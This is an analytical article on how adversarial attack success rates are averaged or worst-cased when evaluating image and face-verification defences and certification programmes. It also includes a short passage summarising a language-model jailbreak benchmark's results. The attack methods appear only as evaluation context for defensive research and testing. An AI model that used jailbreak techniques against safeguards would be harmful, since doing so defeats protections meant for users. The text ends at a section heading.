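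A classifier that relies on the strong clue resists the first attacker but fails against the second, while one that relies on the weak clues resists the second but fails against the first. For suitable limits, no classifier has an average risk below 50%, which is the error rate of one that always gives the same answer. The maximum risk is also at least 50%, because it can never be less than the average. Tramèr and Boneh note that their example is much simpler than real images.

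Trained networks showed a milder trade-off. Models trained against several types of attack usually had 5 to 10 percentage points more error than models trained against each type separately. A handwritten-digit model trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks seemed robust until attacks that do not use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. Its training had hidden the gradients that the other attacks needed without removing the weakness, a problem known as gradient masking. Neither an average nor a pooled rate would have revealed this without a gradient-free attack in the set.

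Even the per-pair worst case can understate what an attacker can do, because an attacker may combine methods. Suppose a genuine pair has a similarity of 0.50 and the threshold is 0.30. Spectacles lower the similarity by 0.15 and makeup lowers it by 0.12, so the pair still matches under either one alone. If the effects add up, wearing both lowers the similarity to 0.23 and the match fails, but the pair still counts as safe under the per-pair worst case, which considers each method separately.

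Tramèr and Boneh studied a more restricted combination, in which the attacker splits a single allowance between two methods. In the spectacles example, half of each would lower the similarity by 0.135, less than the spectacles alone. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for linear classifiers, splitting the allowance between two kinds of ℓp-limited noise never helps the attacker more than choosing the more effective kind for each input. Splitting it between ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or shifts can help more. The behaviour of networks trained on real images was consistent with both results.

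### A small change in the mean and a large change in the worst case

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained classifiers to lower the error against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together. They compared a new method, multi steepest descent (MSD), with five other ways of training on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

Three of the models were each trained on one type of attack. Tramèr and Boneh had proposed two other methods, MAX and AVG. MAX makes one attacked version of an image for each type and trains on the most damaging, while AVG trains on all the versions. MSD builds a single attack from all three types. At every step it calculates the best next move under each limit, keeps the most damaging one, and continues from there, so the attack can switch types from one step to the next.

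For evaluation, Maini and colleagues used gradient and gradient-free attacks, with ten random starts for nearly all of them, on 1,000 test images. Subtracting their accuracies from 100% gives the following success rates, which include clean errors:

| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Family mean | Worst-family rate | Per-image worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 49.3% | 42.7% | 84.0% | 58.7% | 84.0% | 84.4% |
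| ℓ2 only | 71.7% | 38.4% | 53.4% | 54.5% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 99.8% | 100% | 92.1% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| MAX | 55.1% | 38.3% | 60.6% | 51.3% | 60.6% | 65.1% |
| AVG | 57.5% | 35.0% | 46.0% | 46.2% | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| MSD | 52.0% | 35.7% | 47.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% | 53.0% |

All three summaries rank the six models in the same order here, but the gaps between models depend on the summary. MSD's mean is only 1.3 points below AVG's, while its per-image worst case is 6.4 points lower. MSD does 5.5 points better against ℓ∞ attacks and slightly worse against the other two families, so these differences largely cancel out in the mean. The ℓ∞ improvement matters most because an attacker free to choose would mostly use ℓ∞ attacks on both models.

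The last two columns also show how much the attack families overlap in the images they succeed on. For MSD, letting the attacker choose the family for each image adds 1.0 point to the worst-family rate. For MAX it adds 4.5 points, so more of the images on which ℓ1 attacks failed were vulnerable to another family.

The ℓ1-only model shows why each family needs more than one attack. It resisted ℓ1 PGD reasonably well, but the ℓ1 attack success rate was 92.1% when gradient-free attacks were included.

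MAX trains directly on the most damaging attack for each image, yet AVG does better on CIFAR-10 when each image is scored against its worst attack. MAX does better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A defence can therefore be trained against an average and evaluated against the worst case, and this sometimes gives a better result than training against the worst case.

The MNIST results also include a reversal like the one between defences A and B. B-ABS, an earlier defence, reduces each image to black and white and uses a separate generative model for each digit. The three types of attack had success rates of 23%, 61% and 18% against B-ABS, with a mean of 34.0%, and 37.3%, 32.1% and 35.0% against MSD, with a mean of 34.8%. B-ABS has a slightly lower mean, but its per-image worst case is at least 61%, compared with 41.6% for MSD.

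The two sets of figures are not fully comparable. Maini and colleagues took the B-ABS results from an earlier paper, which used a smaller ℓ2 budget and limited the number of changed pixels instead of the ℓ1 size. The smaller ℓ2 budget makes B-ABS look better than it would have under the conditions used for MSD, so MSD's lead in the worst case is probably real, but B-ABS's small lead on the mean may not be.

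### Two leaderboards with different winners

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. The types included colour changes, small pixel movements and elastic distortion, as well as the usual ℓp attacks.

Some of these attacks are much harder to resist than others. To allow for this, they divided each model's accuracy by that of a reference model trained on exactly the same attack:

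score = 100 × accuracy of the defended model / accuracy of the reference model

If the reference model reaches 40% and the defended one 20%, the score is 50. The reference is a fairly small network, so a larger defended model can score above 100. One leaderboard uses the average score over the 180 attacks, and the other uses the lowest.

The highest average was 67.76, but the highest minimum was 3.30. A score of 3.30 means at least one attack reduced the model's accuracy to 3.3% or less, while random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The top three models on the worst-case leaderboard were fourth, fifth and sixth on the average-score leaderboard. They also had the lowest accuracy on clean images.

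Dai and colleagues' "worst case" differs from Tramèr and Boneh's maximum risk. Dai and colleagues average over images first and then take the lowest score under any attack, so their attacker must use the same attack on every image. They make one exception, pooling two attacks image by image because both work under the same limit on how different an image may look. An attacker who could choose among all 180 attacks for each image would do at least as well as the most damaging single attack.

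The lowest score also depends on how strong the strongest attacks are. If a benchmark includes changes so large that almost no model withstands them, the minimum will be close to zero for all models and will barely distinguish between defences. Dividing by a reference model's score helps, but one extreme attack can still determine the result while the other 179 have no effect on it.

The average and lowest scores can move in opposite directions during training. When Dai and colleagues trained one type of model for longer, its average score generally rose and its lowest score fell. Elastic distortion caused the drop, since the lowest score for every other type of attack improved. A researcher who looked only at the average would have kept training. Adding a million synthetic images to the training data raised the average considerably but left the lowest score about the same.

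*Auto-ART* (2026) found a similar gap with fewer types of attack when it tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. Accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 points lower than accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone, and accuracy for the worst norm was 23.5 points lower, so the average showed only about half of the loss. ℓ1 attacks were consistently the most effective against models trained on ℓ∞ attacks, so adding an ℓ1 test would have exposed most of the problem.

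### When an average is the right number

Tramèr and Boneh argue for average risk on the grounds that it reflects every type of attack. A worst-family rate does not change if a defence improves against every family but the worst, so it is a poor guide for a researcher studying the effect of a change to the defence.

An average can hide a trade-off if the gains and losses cancel. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trained models on ℓp attacks, which add size-limited noise to an image, and on 18 semantic attacks, which transform its content. Giving the ℓp attacks more weight in training improved robustness against them and shifted the emphasis away from the semantic attacks, but overall robust accuracy remained stable.

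Averages are also less sensitive to chance than the worst-family rate. Suppose a researcher tests defence B on a separate sample of 100 pairs for each of three families, and the true rate is 14% for every family. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the highest of the three will be about 17% on average. The mean of the three will average 14%, with a standard error of 2 points. The worst-family rate overstates the true rate by more when there are more families or fewer pairs.

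The best case for an average is when the operator knows how often each attack occurs. Dai and colleagues express this as an expected error. If pₖ is the share of attacks that come from family k, then

expected success rate = Σₖ pₖ · ASRₖ

The ordinary family mean is the special case in which all families are equally common. An operator can also multiply each term by the loss from a successful attack, which gives the expected loss per attack. An attack that usually empties a bank account should count for more than one that usually unlocks a stolen phone.

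For defences A and B, let w be the share of attacks that use warping, and suppose the others are evenly divided between FGSM and makeup. A's expected success rate is then

3% · (1 − w) + 30% · w = 3% + 27% · w

B's attack success rate is 14% whatever the mix. A has the lower rate if warping makes up less than about 41% of attacks. If warping makes up 10% of the attacks in the operator's fraud records, A's expected rate is 5.7%, and installing it looks like an easy decision.

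But records from before the installation describe attackers facing a different system. If attackers notice that warping works best against A and switch to it, w rises and A's rate climbs towards 30%. How quickly this happens depends on whether they can see which attempts succeed and how hard it is to change methods. An operator who expects them to switch easily should give more weight to the worst-family rate, even if the average over past attacks is low.

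## What does a published defence table show when read attack by attack?

VeriFace, a defence from 2023, is a good historical example because Sayed and colleagues published each attack's success rate next to the average.

The attacks targeted FaceNet, which treated two photographs as showing different people if the distance between their embeddings was above 1.1, the reported threshold for a false match rate of 0.1%. All the attacks were dodging attacks, tested on 3,000 same-person pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The attacker knew FaceNet but not the defence in front of it.

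The researchers compared VeriFace's removal step, total variation minimisation followed by a learned purifier, with four fixed transformations. Principal component analysis kept the 36 strongest components of each image, and a patchwise version kept 13 components of each 13-by-13-pixel patch. Bit-depth reduction lowered the depth from 8 bits to 5, and wavelet denoising kept only the coarsest layer of the image.

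| Defence | AdvFaces | PGD | FGSM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.87% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.59% |
| Wavelet denoising | 21.57% | 4.26% | 12.2% | 12.68% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 16.43% | 2.67% | 10.27% | 9.79% |
| Principal components | 16.1% | 2.63% | 9.97% | 9.57% |
| Patchwise principal components | 15.07% | 2.63% | 9.8% | 9.17% |
| VeriFace | 14.03% | 1.77% | 6.5% | 7.43% |

### What the mean of 7.43% conceals

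AdvFaces, the generative attack, succeeded against VeriFace on 14.03% of pairs, almost twice the mean for the three attacks. A dodger who used it would succeed about once in seven attempts, compared with once in thirteen at the mean rate. The mean is low partly because the other two attacks, FGSM and PGD, are both gradient attacks and are counted separately. Counting them as one family and AdvFaces as another raises the mean to 9.1%.

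The abstract gives an attack success rate of 6.5%, and the conclusion presents this as the result for all three attacks. In the table, 6.5% is the rate for FGSM alone.

VeriFace's lead over patchwise principal components, the next best defence, is 1.73 points on the mean. Converting the percentages back into pairs shows where the lead comes from:

| Attack | Successes against patchwise | Successes against VeriFace | Difference | Share of the lead | Reduction in successes |
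|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFaces | 452 | 421 | 31 | 20% | 7% |
| PGD | 79 | 53 | 26 | 17% | 33% |
| FGSM | 294 | 195 | 99 | 63% | 34% |

Sayed and colleagues trained the purifier on images altered by FGSM and PGD, and these two attacks account for 80% of VeriFace's lead over the patchwise method, which is not trained on attacks. With VeriFace, the two attacks succeeded about a third less often than with the patchwise method, but AdvFaces, which the purifier had not seen, succeeded only 7% less often. VeriFace's advantage against new attacks is therefore likely to be smaller than the means suggest.

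VeriFace still has the lowest rate in every column, so it would rank first under any weighted average of the three attacks and under the worst-family rate. In this table, the mean is misleading about the size of the risk but does not change the order of the defences.

In their commentary, the researchers wrongly call wavelet denoising the next best defence after VeriFace. Every attack succeeds more often against wavelet denoising than against any of the other four defences.

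### How much did the purifier contribute?

Patchwise principal components lowered the mean attack success rate from 99.59% to 9.17%, a drop 98% as large as VeriFace's. The learned purifier could therefore add only a little to what this simple transformation achieves.

The purifying network may have added even less than the table suggests. Sayed and colleagues list total variation minimisation among the methods they compared, but the table has no row for it. VeriFace smooths the image this way before purifying it, so that row would have separated the smoothing's effect from the network's.

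The fixed transformations also did surprisingly well. Reducing the image to 5 bits cut PGD's success rate from 99% to 2.67%, whereas in Mahmoudifar's tests a harsher reduction to 4 bits cut it only from 66% to 47.25%. The two studies used different attack strengths, thresholds and mixtures of dodging and impersonation, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large. One possible explanation is that another step, such as resizing the attacked image, had already weakened the attack. That would also explain why three different transformations failed on almost the same number of PGD pairs (79, 79 and 80). The paper does not report a run with the same resizing and no transformation, which would test this explanation.

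The purifier may also have been tested on its training data. The researchers trained it on 6,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, 3,000 of the same person and 3,000 of different people. They tested it on 3,000 same-person pairs from the same collection, and the paper does not make clear whether these were the same 3,000. The collection has plenty of other pairs, so a separate test set was possible.

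If the pairs overlapped, the purifier was trained on the test photographs, with the clean versions as targets. This would have helped it most against FGSM and PGD, but would not have helped the fixed transformations. VeriFace's larger gains on those two attacks fit this explanation, but they would also appear if the purifier had learned to recognise the two kinds of perturbation.

The attack strengths are uncertain too. The text gives FGSM budgets of 0.1 to 0.4, but the detector tables give 0.01 to 0.04. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest budget is about 102 of 255 brightness levels in the text and 10 in the tables. The removal table has one figure per attack and no budgets, so a reader cannot tell whether the 6.5% comes from one setting or an average over several.

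### What is missing from the removal table

Sayed and colleagues applied the defences to both clean and attacked images, but they do not report the errors on the clean ones. The PGD column gives a rough ceiling for the false non-match rate on clean images. The PGD rate covers all 3,000 pairs, so it should include most pairs that VeriFace would have rejected without an attack. The clean false non-match rate is therefore probably below about 1.8%, unless the purifier, which was trained on attacked images, distorts clean ones more.

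The table does not measure false matches, because the test included no pairs of different people. The paper also does not mention resetting the threshold of 1.1 for each defence. A defence that made all faces look more alike would have done well in every column. The researchers chose the settings of the fixed transformations to give the lowest attack success rate, which favours settings that remove a lot of detail. Some of the rivals' low attack success rates may therefore have come with more false matches.

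For the same reason, the results say nothing about impersonation. The researchers concentrated on dodging because earlier work had found it more successful.

The per-pair worst case is the share of pairs on which at least one attack succeeds. It lies between 14.03% and 22.3% for VeriFace and between 15.07% and 27.5% for patchwise principal components. Because these ranges overlap, VeriFace could do worse on this measure even though it leads in every column. This would happen if different attacks succeeded on different pairs against VeriFace but on the same pairs against the patchwise method.

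The table also includes no adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an evaluation should cover four things: accuracy on genuine images, security, performance across different attacks and attackers, and resistance to adaptive attacks. They called the last of these the most challenging and complained that many papers overlook it. The VeriFace test covers three attacks by one kind of attacker, who does not know that the defence exists.

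### A detector that misses one attack completely

VeriFace also has a detector that extracts features with MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, and classifies them with a second network. Sayed and colleagues trained three versions, each on clean images and one type of attack, and tested them on 3,000 clean and 3,000 attacked samples. The tests covered AdvFaces at one strength, FGSM at four and PGD at three. The entries are accuracies, so random guessing would score about 50%.

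| Trained on | AdvFaces | FGSM | PGD | Mean of eight columns | Mean of three families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFaces | 94.83% | 95.38% | 95.40% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| PGD | 50.05% | 97.13–99.98% | 89.18–100% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| FGSM | 50.02% | 94.85–99.97% | 98.60–99.98% | 92.9% | 82.7% |

The version trained on FGSM has a mean accuracy of 92.9% over the eight columns, but its accuracy on AdvFaces is no better than chance. This failure has little effect on the mean because seven of the eight columns come from FGSM and PGD. Weighting the three attacks equally lowers the mean to 82.7%, and treating FGSM and PGD as one family lowers it to about 75%.

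The detector caught only one or two of the 3,000 AdvFaces images, if the clean samples were the same in every column. Its 50.02% accuracy on AdvFaces doesn't show this by itself, because a detector that caught half the attacks and raised false alarms on half the clean images would score about the same. But at the two higher PGD strengths, it classified 5,999 of 6,000 samples correctly, so it made at most one mistake on clean samples. At least 2,999 of the 3,001 samples it classified correctly on AdvFaces must therefore have been clean, which leaves one or two attacks.

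The five other detectors in the comparison had the same weakness as VeriFace. When trained on FGSM, they all scored between 49.9% and 50.12% on AdvFaces.

Training the detector on AdvFaces worked much better because it then also recognised FGSM and PGD. Its accuracy on those attacks stayed between 95.38% and 95.40% across seven columns, most likely because it flagged almost every attacked image at every strength and made the same mistakes on clean images each time. If so, it wrongly flagged about 276 of 3,000 clean images, or 9%.

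The versions trained on FGSM and AdvFaces have similar means over the eight columns, 92.9% and 95.3%, but fail in different ways. The FGSM-trained version lets nearly every AdvFaces image through, while the AdvFaces-trained version probably raises a false alarm on about one clean photograph in eleven.

In their discussion, Sayed and colleagues claim a detection rate above 98% for every type of attack, including AdvFaces, but none of the three versions exceeds 94.83% on AdvFaces in the tables. The claim might come from a separate count in the paper, in which the detector correctly classified 2,944 of 3,000 attacked samples (98.1%). The paper does not state which attack that count covers, and the count's overall accuracy of 99.05% matches none of VeriFace's entries in the tables.

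The researchers also state that VeriFace beat the other detectors on every attack and strength. But among the versions trained on AdvFaces, one based on Inception-V3 was more accurate than VeriFace in five of the eight columns. It reached 97.78% on the strongest PGD attack, compared with 95.40% for VeriFace, but fell to 78.95% on the strongest FGSM attack. VeriFace had higher mean and worst-column accuracy, which is still a good reason to prefer it.

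The paper gives no success rate for the detector and the purifier working together. In a later survey of the field, Kilany and Mahfouz, two of the VeriFace researchers, warn that add-on defences may overfit to particular attacks. The detection results are a clear example of such overfitting.

### The same reading applied to a 2025 competition

Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, report each competing system's attack success rate, both overall and for each attack. They computed the gradient attacks on ArcFace and tested them on systems whose details the attacker did not know.

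SI-FGSM is a version of FGSM that uses several scaled copies of the image to transfer better between models, and PI-FGSM adds noise in small patches. Grid occlusion draws black lines over the face, and the significant-bit attack changes the most important bits of each pixel value. Both make visible changes and use no gradients.

Team-Roma, the winner, blurred each image before passing it to FaceNet. Another team, Gradient Ascent, cleaned images with a restoration network, and SaeidUCC trained its model on PGD attacks. The table gives the equal error rate on clean images, followed by the attack success rates. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. The table leaves out Gradient Ascent's second entry, which had very similar results.

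| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, equal error rate | 4.11% | 12.90% | 39.24% |
| Dodging, grid occlusion | 71.09% | 73.15% | 53.83% |
| Dodging, significant bits | 81.75% | 99.95% | 94.98% |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.63% | 27.57% | 41.15% |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.00% | 20.81% | 41.30% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.84% | 13.87% | 46.82% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.10% | 10.86% | 47.08% |
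| Published overall rate | 30.84% | 35.44% | 52.50% |
| Simple average of the six rates | 38.9% | 41.0% | 54.2% |

Team-Roma's overall rate of 30.84% combines attack success rates that range from 6.10% to 81.75%. It is hard to interpret because Tremoço and colleagues do not explain how they combined the attacks. The simple average is 38.9%. The test had 220,000 impersonation attacks and 44,000 dodging attacks, so weighting by the number of attacked pairs would give about 19.5%, assuming that each method made an equal share of the attacks of its type.

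The overall rate also combines results for the attacker's two goals. Team-Roma averages 51.9% for dodging and 13.0% for impersonation. Gradient Ascent averages 12.4% for impersonation, so the order of the two teams depends on the goal. By contrast, no choice of weights could change which defence came first in VeriFace's removal table. Team-Roma would still be the better choice for most operators, since its error rate on clean images is less than a third of Gradient Ascent's.

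Clean errors matter even more for SaeidUCC. It had the lowest attack success rate under grid occlusion and also ranked first on that attack by the organisers' combined score. But its equal error rate on unattacked photographs was 39.24%, not much better than guessing.

Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging did more damage than impersonation for every team. Only PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM appear under both goals. On those two attacks, the conclusion holds for Team-Roma and both Gradient Ascent entries but not for SaeidUCC, against which impersonation had higher success rates.

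In the competition's separate test of detectors, Team-Roma again did well overall but was weak against one attack. Its detector scored 0.9888 overall and 0.7730 on grid occlusion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of clean and attacked images.

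## How do established test programmes combine attack types?

Organisations that certify face verification products must decide how to treat a product that stops most types of attack but fails against one. They mainly test products against presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photograph, a screen or a mask up to the camera. Neither Android nor the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords, relies on an average alone.

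### Why testers rate each attack type separately

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, sorts the objects an attacker might use into species. A species is a class of objects made by the same method, such as silicone masks of different people.

The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), compares two systems tested with ten species of attack. The first detects every attack from nine species but none from the tenth. The second detects 85% of attacks from each species.

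| | Average share of attacks missed | Share missed for the worst species |
|---|---|---|
| First system | 10% | 100% |
| Second system | 15% | 15% |

Under the standard, the first system is worse for a security analysis, because an attacker who learned about the tenth species could defeat it every time. The first system would be better only if something prevented attackers from using that species.

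ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2017), since replaced by a newer edition, sets the general rule that evaluators analyse and rate each species separately. It also states that an error rate above zero proves only that a species can succeed, since a more skilled tester might succeed more often. It adds that evaluators testing security can reasonably assume that the attacker always uses objects of the best possible quality.

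For a complete verification system, the rate is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impersonation attempts with one species that the system accepts. IAPAR is therefore an attack success rate for a single species.

### FIDO's limit on every attack type

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (version 4.1, 6 January 2025) sets limits on this rate. An accredited laboratory tests each product with 14 species, six from Level A and eight from Level B, which are harder to make. For biometric components in phones and other sign-in devices, the limit is 15% at the two lower certification levels and 7% at the two higher ones. The limit applies to each species separately, so the species with the highest rate determines whether the product meets it.

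Early drafts were more lenient. In January 2018, the attack success rate had to be below 20% for five of the six Level A species and three of the four Level B species, but only below 50% for the other two. A product could have passed even if two kinds of attack each succeeded almost half the time.

FIDO has a separate programme for remote identity checks, in which software compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. It limits the success rate of each attack species to 7% and requires that fewer than 4% of all attack transactions succeed. If the laboratory tries every species equally often, the second rule limits the mean success rate across species. At most seven of the 14 species could then reach 7%, even if the other seven never succeeded. A product that stays within the limit on every species can therefore still fail because its average is too high, and a low average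 cannot make up for a bad result on one species.

The laboratory keeps the threshold fixed and also measures how often the product accepts strangers and rejects genuine users. For remote identity checks, the false reject rate must be below 5% or 7%, depending on the level and on how the system obtains the document photograph. A product that stopped every mask by rejecting everyone would exceed this limit and fail.

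All these rates are per transaction, and FIDO allows up to five transactions in a remote identity check. If each had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who used all five would get through about 30% of the time (1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.304). Repeated attempts with the same mask are probably not independent, so the true figure could be much lower.

### Android's mixture of averages and caps

Android's compatibility rules for version 17 require phone manufacturers to meet limits on the spoof acceptance rate, the share of presentation attacks that unlock the device. The rules set these limits for three classes of biometric sensor, and only Class 3, the strictest, may release the cryptographic keys that apps keep on the phone.

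| Class | All species together | Level A | Level B | Any single species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 7% | 20% | 40% (7% recommended) |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% (20% recommended) |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% (30% recommended) |

Suppose a laboratory tries 14 species 100 times each on a product. Thirteen species succeed once each, and the other, a kind of Level B mask, succeeds 38 times. In total, 51 of the 1,400 attacks succeed.

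| Rule | Product's rate | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android Class 3, all species | 3.6% | 7% | Pass |
| Android Class 3, Level A | 1% | 7% | Pass |
| Android Class 3, Level B | 5.6% | 20% | Pass |
| Android Class 3, any single species | 38% | 40% | Pass |
| FIDO remote identity, all species | 3.6% | Below 4% | Pass |
| FIDO remote identity, each species | 38% | 7% | Fail |

The product meets both programmes' limits on the average, although someone with the right mask gets in more than a third of the time. FIDO would refuse to certify it, but Android's spoofing rules would allow it in Class 3 because their 7% limit for a single species is only a recommendation.

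Without the 40% cap, a system could pass even if one mask succeeded 98 times out of 100, provided the other 13 species always failed. The overall rate would then be exactly 7% and the Level B rate 12.25%.

### How Android keeps weak attacks out of the average

A tester could lower an average attack success rate by adding attacks that never work. Android's test guide, *Measure biometric unlock security*, excludes such attacks. Tests with an attack species are valid only if that species can pass as the enrolled person when the product's spoof detection is missing or switched off.

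The tester must also find the conditions in which each species works best. She varies its position and presentation, keeps the position that unlocks the phone most reliably, and then measures the success rate. Android's test therefore uses the worst case within each species before pooling the results across species.

To measure the rate, she enrols E faces, at least ten, and makes U attempts on each, also at least ten. If Sᵢ is the number of successful attempts on face i, then

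spoof acceptance rate = Σᵢ Sᵢ / (U · E)

The minimum is therefore 100 attempts. If they were independent and the measured rate was 7%, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could be between 2% and 12%. Android gives the same range for the margin of error it recommends, though its table lists 385 attempts per person for that margin. Many attempts on the same ten faces also reveal little about how the product would perform on other people.

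Android and FIDO use different denominators. Android leaves out attempts in which the phone does not capture enough data to try a match. FIDO divides by all attack transactions and does not count a failure to capture the face as a successful attack. Suppose a tester presents a mask 150 times, the camera gets no usable image 15 times, and 10 attacks succeed. If each transaction consists of one attempt, the rate is 6.7% (10/150) by FIDO's method and 7.4% (10/135) by Android's, so the phone would meet a 7% limit only by FIDO's method.

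### Counting morphs that work on several systems

A morph is a blended photograph that lets two people share a passport, and it succeeds only if it matches both of them. The photograph stays in the passport for years, during which the two people may encounter different recognition systems and have several new photographs taken. A morph that works every time on all systems is therefore much more useful to them than one that works once on one system. Researchers distinguish the two using the morphing attack potential, a table in which each cell gives the share of morphs that match both contributors in at least r attempts each, on at least c systems.

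Suppose a researcher tests 100 morphs on two systems, with two new photographs of each contributor:

| Successful attempts per contributor | On at least one system | On both systems |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 80% | 50% |
| Both | 60% | 30% |

The rates cannot increase from left to right or from top to bottom, because each step adds a condition. The 80% describes travellers who can choose the system and try again after a failure. The 30% comes closer to describing travellers who cannot choose the gate and get only one attempt at each.

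A single average over systems would hide this distinction. The average success rate would be 50% if half the morphs succeeded on both systems and the other half on neither, but also if every morph succeeded on exactly one system.

Pooling different morphing methods creates the same problem as pooling masks and prints. If morphs from one method work on both systems 60% of the time and morphs from another never do, a test with equal numbers of each gives a pooled success rate of 30%. A separate table for each method shows which one a passport office needs to worry about.

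### Pairing attack rates with a baseline for language models

Tests of language models also have to combine many attacks, but they measure something different. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse to provide. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 264 harmful requests in eleven subject categories. Each model received the requests both in plain form and altered by jailbreak techniques. The attack success rate is the share of responses to altered requests that break the benchmark's safety standard.

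Some models give unsafe responses even to the plain requests, so Maple and colleagues report that baseline rate too. Across all models, the rate of unsafe responses was 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for altered ones. They call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap. The equivalent for a face verification system is its error under attack minus its clean error.

The baseline matters a great deal in some categories:

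| Subject of the request | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, altered request | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

The two attack success rates are nearly the same, but jailbreaks account for almost all of the first and none of the second. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have detected the jailbreaks or failed to interpret the altered requests, or the automated judge may have made errors.

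The results also include a success rate for each group of attacks. The two most effective groups averaged 35.7% and 32.8% across the models, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for several others. However, each model's grade depends on its overall rate relative to a reference model. With eleven attacks used equally often, a model that always failed against one and never against the others would have an overall rate of 9.1%, as would a model that failed 9.1% of the time against each. Both would get the same grade, although an attacker could always defeat the first by using the one attack it fails against.

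The judge's errors make the absolute rates hard to trust. When Maple and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human ratings, it had labelled 37.9% of safe responses unsafe and 16.4% of unsafe responses safe. If those error rates held throughout the benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would score 37.9%, twice the measured overall rate. The judge's error rates must therefore have been different on the benchmark's own responses. Face verification doesn't need such a judge, because the researcher knows who is in each photograph.

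### What carries over to digital perturbations

Reporting the worst attack type is as useful for digital perturbations as for masks. A test can also limit both the worst type and the average, as FIDO's rules for remote identity checks do, without letting one compensate for the other. Android requires that an attack work without spoof detection, and the direct equivalent here is to require that it work against the undefended recognition model. An attack that rarely does is of little use for measuring the defence.

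These programmes' pass marks do not apply to adversarial defences. They cover only impersonation, so a product that meets a 7% limit may still make it easy for people to avoid being recognised. They also cover only attacks presented to the camera, whereas an attacker who has altered an image file usually has to bypass the camera to submit it.

Both programmes deal with such injected images mainly by making injection harder. For remote identity checks, FIDO requires the vendor to document its protections, and the laboratory checks the documentation. Android requires Class 2 and Class 3 sensors to prevent a compromised operating system from inserting data that would falsely unlock the phone. Neither rule involves measuring how often an injected perturbation would fool the recognition model. Android's spoof tests also leave out patterns and lights designed to confuse face recognition, though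 its guide says future research may well show that these work.

Separate limits for easy and hard attacks also suit digital perturbations less well. Android allows Level B species a higher success rate than Level A species, probably because fewer attackers can make them. But one skilled person can do the difficult part of a digital attack, such as training the AdvFaces generator, and others can then repeat the attack with almost no effort.

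The largest difference is that a list of attack types covers less for digital perturbations than for masks. A finished mask stays the same when a manufacturer improves its product, so a laboratory can buy or make one set and use it on every product. Even then, ISO/IEC warns that the laboratory cannot assume results for one set hold for another, and that current materials would allow tens of thousands of species of fake fingerprint alone. An attacker can also recompute a perturbation against each new defence. Android's test includes a search for the position in which each mask works best, but a test that uses only saved images made for the undefended model has no equivalent step.

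## Does a low rate hold against an attacker who knows the defence?

A low attack success rate can mean that the defence works or that the attacks in the test were weak. To find out which, a researcher has to attack the defended system itself, using everything she knows about the defence. Many pre-processing defences that looked strong in easier tests have failed against such attacks.

### Why a measured rate is only a lower bound

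Let S(xᵢ) be the set of all images that the threat model allows an attacker to make from probe xᵢ. The best possible attacker succeeds on a pair if any image in the set leads to the wrong decision he wants:

best possible rate = (1/N) · Σᵢ max 1[x′ succeeds on pair i], with the maximum over all x′ in S(xᵢ)

A real attack examines a few images from the set and returns one. If that image works, the best attacker would also have succeeded on that pair, so the measured rate cannot exceed the best possible rate on the same pairs, provided the defence always gives the same answer to the same image. The measured rate can be lower, because another image in the set might work when the returned one fails.

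The gap between a defence's average and worst-case performance can be large because the set of possible inputs is enormous. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing any failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly.

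Combining results from several attacks that ignore a defence does not show how well it resists an attacker who knows it. Suppose three attacks that ignore a purifier succeed on 5%, 8% and 11% of pairs. Their mean is 8%, the highest rate is 11%, and at most 24% of pairs fail under at least one of them. An attack designed for this purifier could still succeed on 70%, and none of those figures would reveal it. Reporting the maximum prevents an average from hiding a strong attack, but only if the evaluation includes one.

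### Three ways to attack the same system

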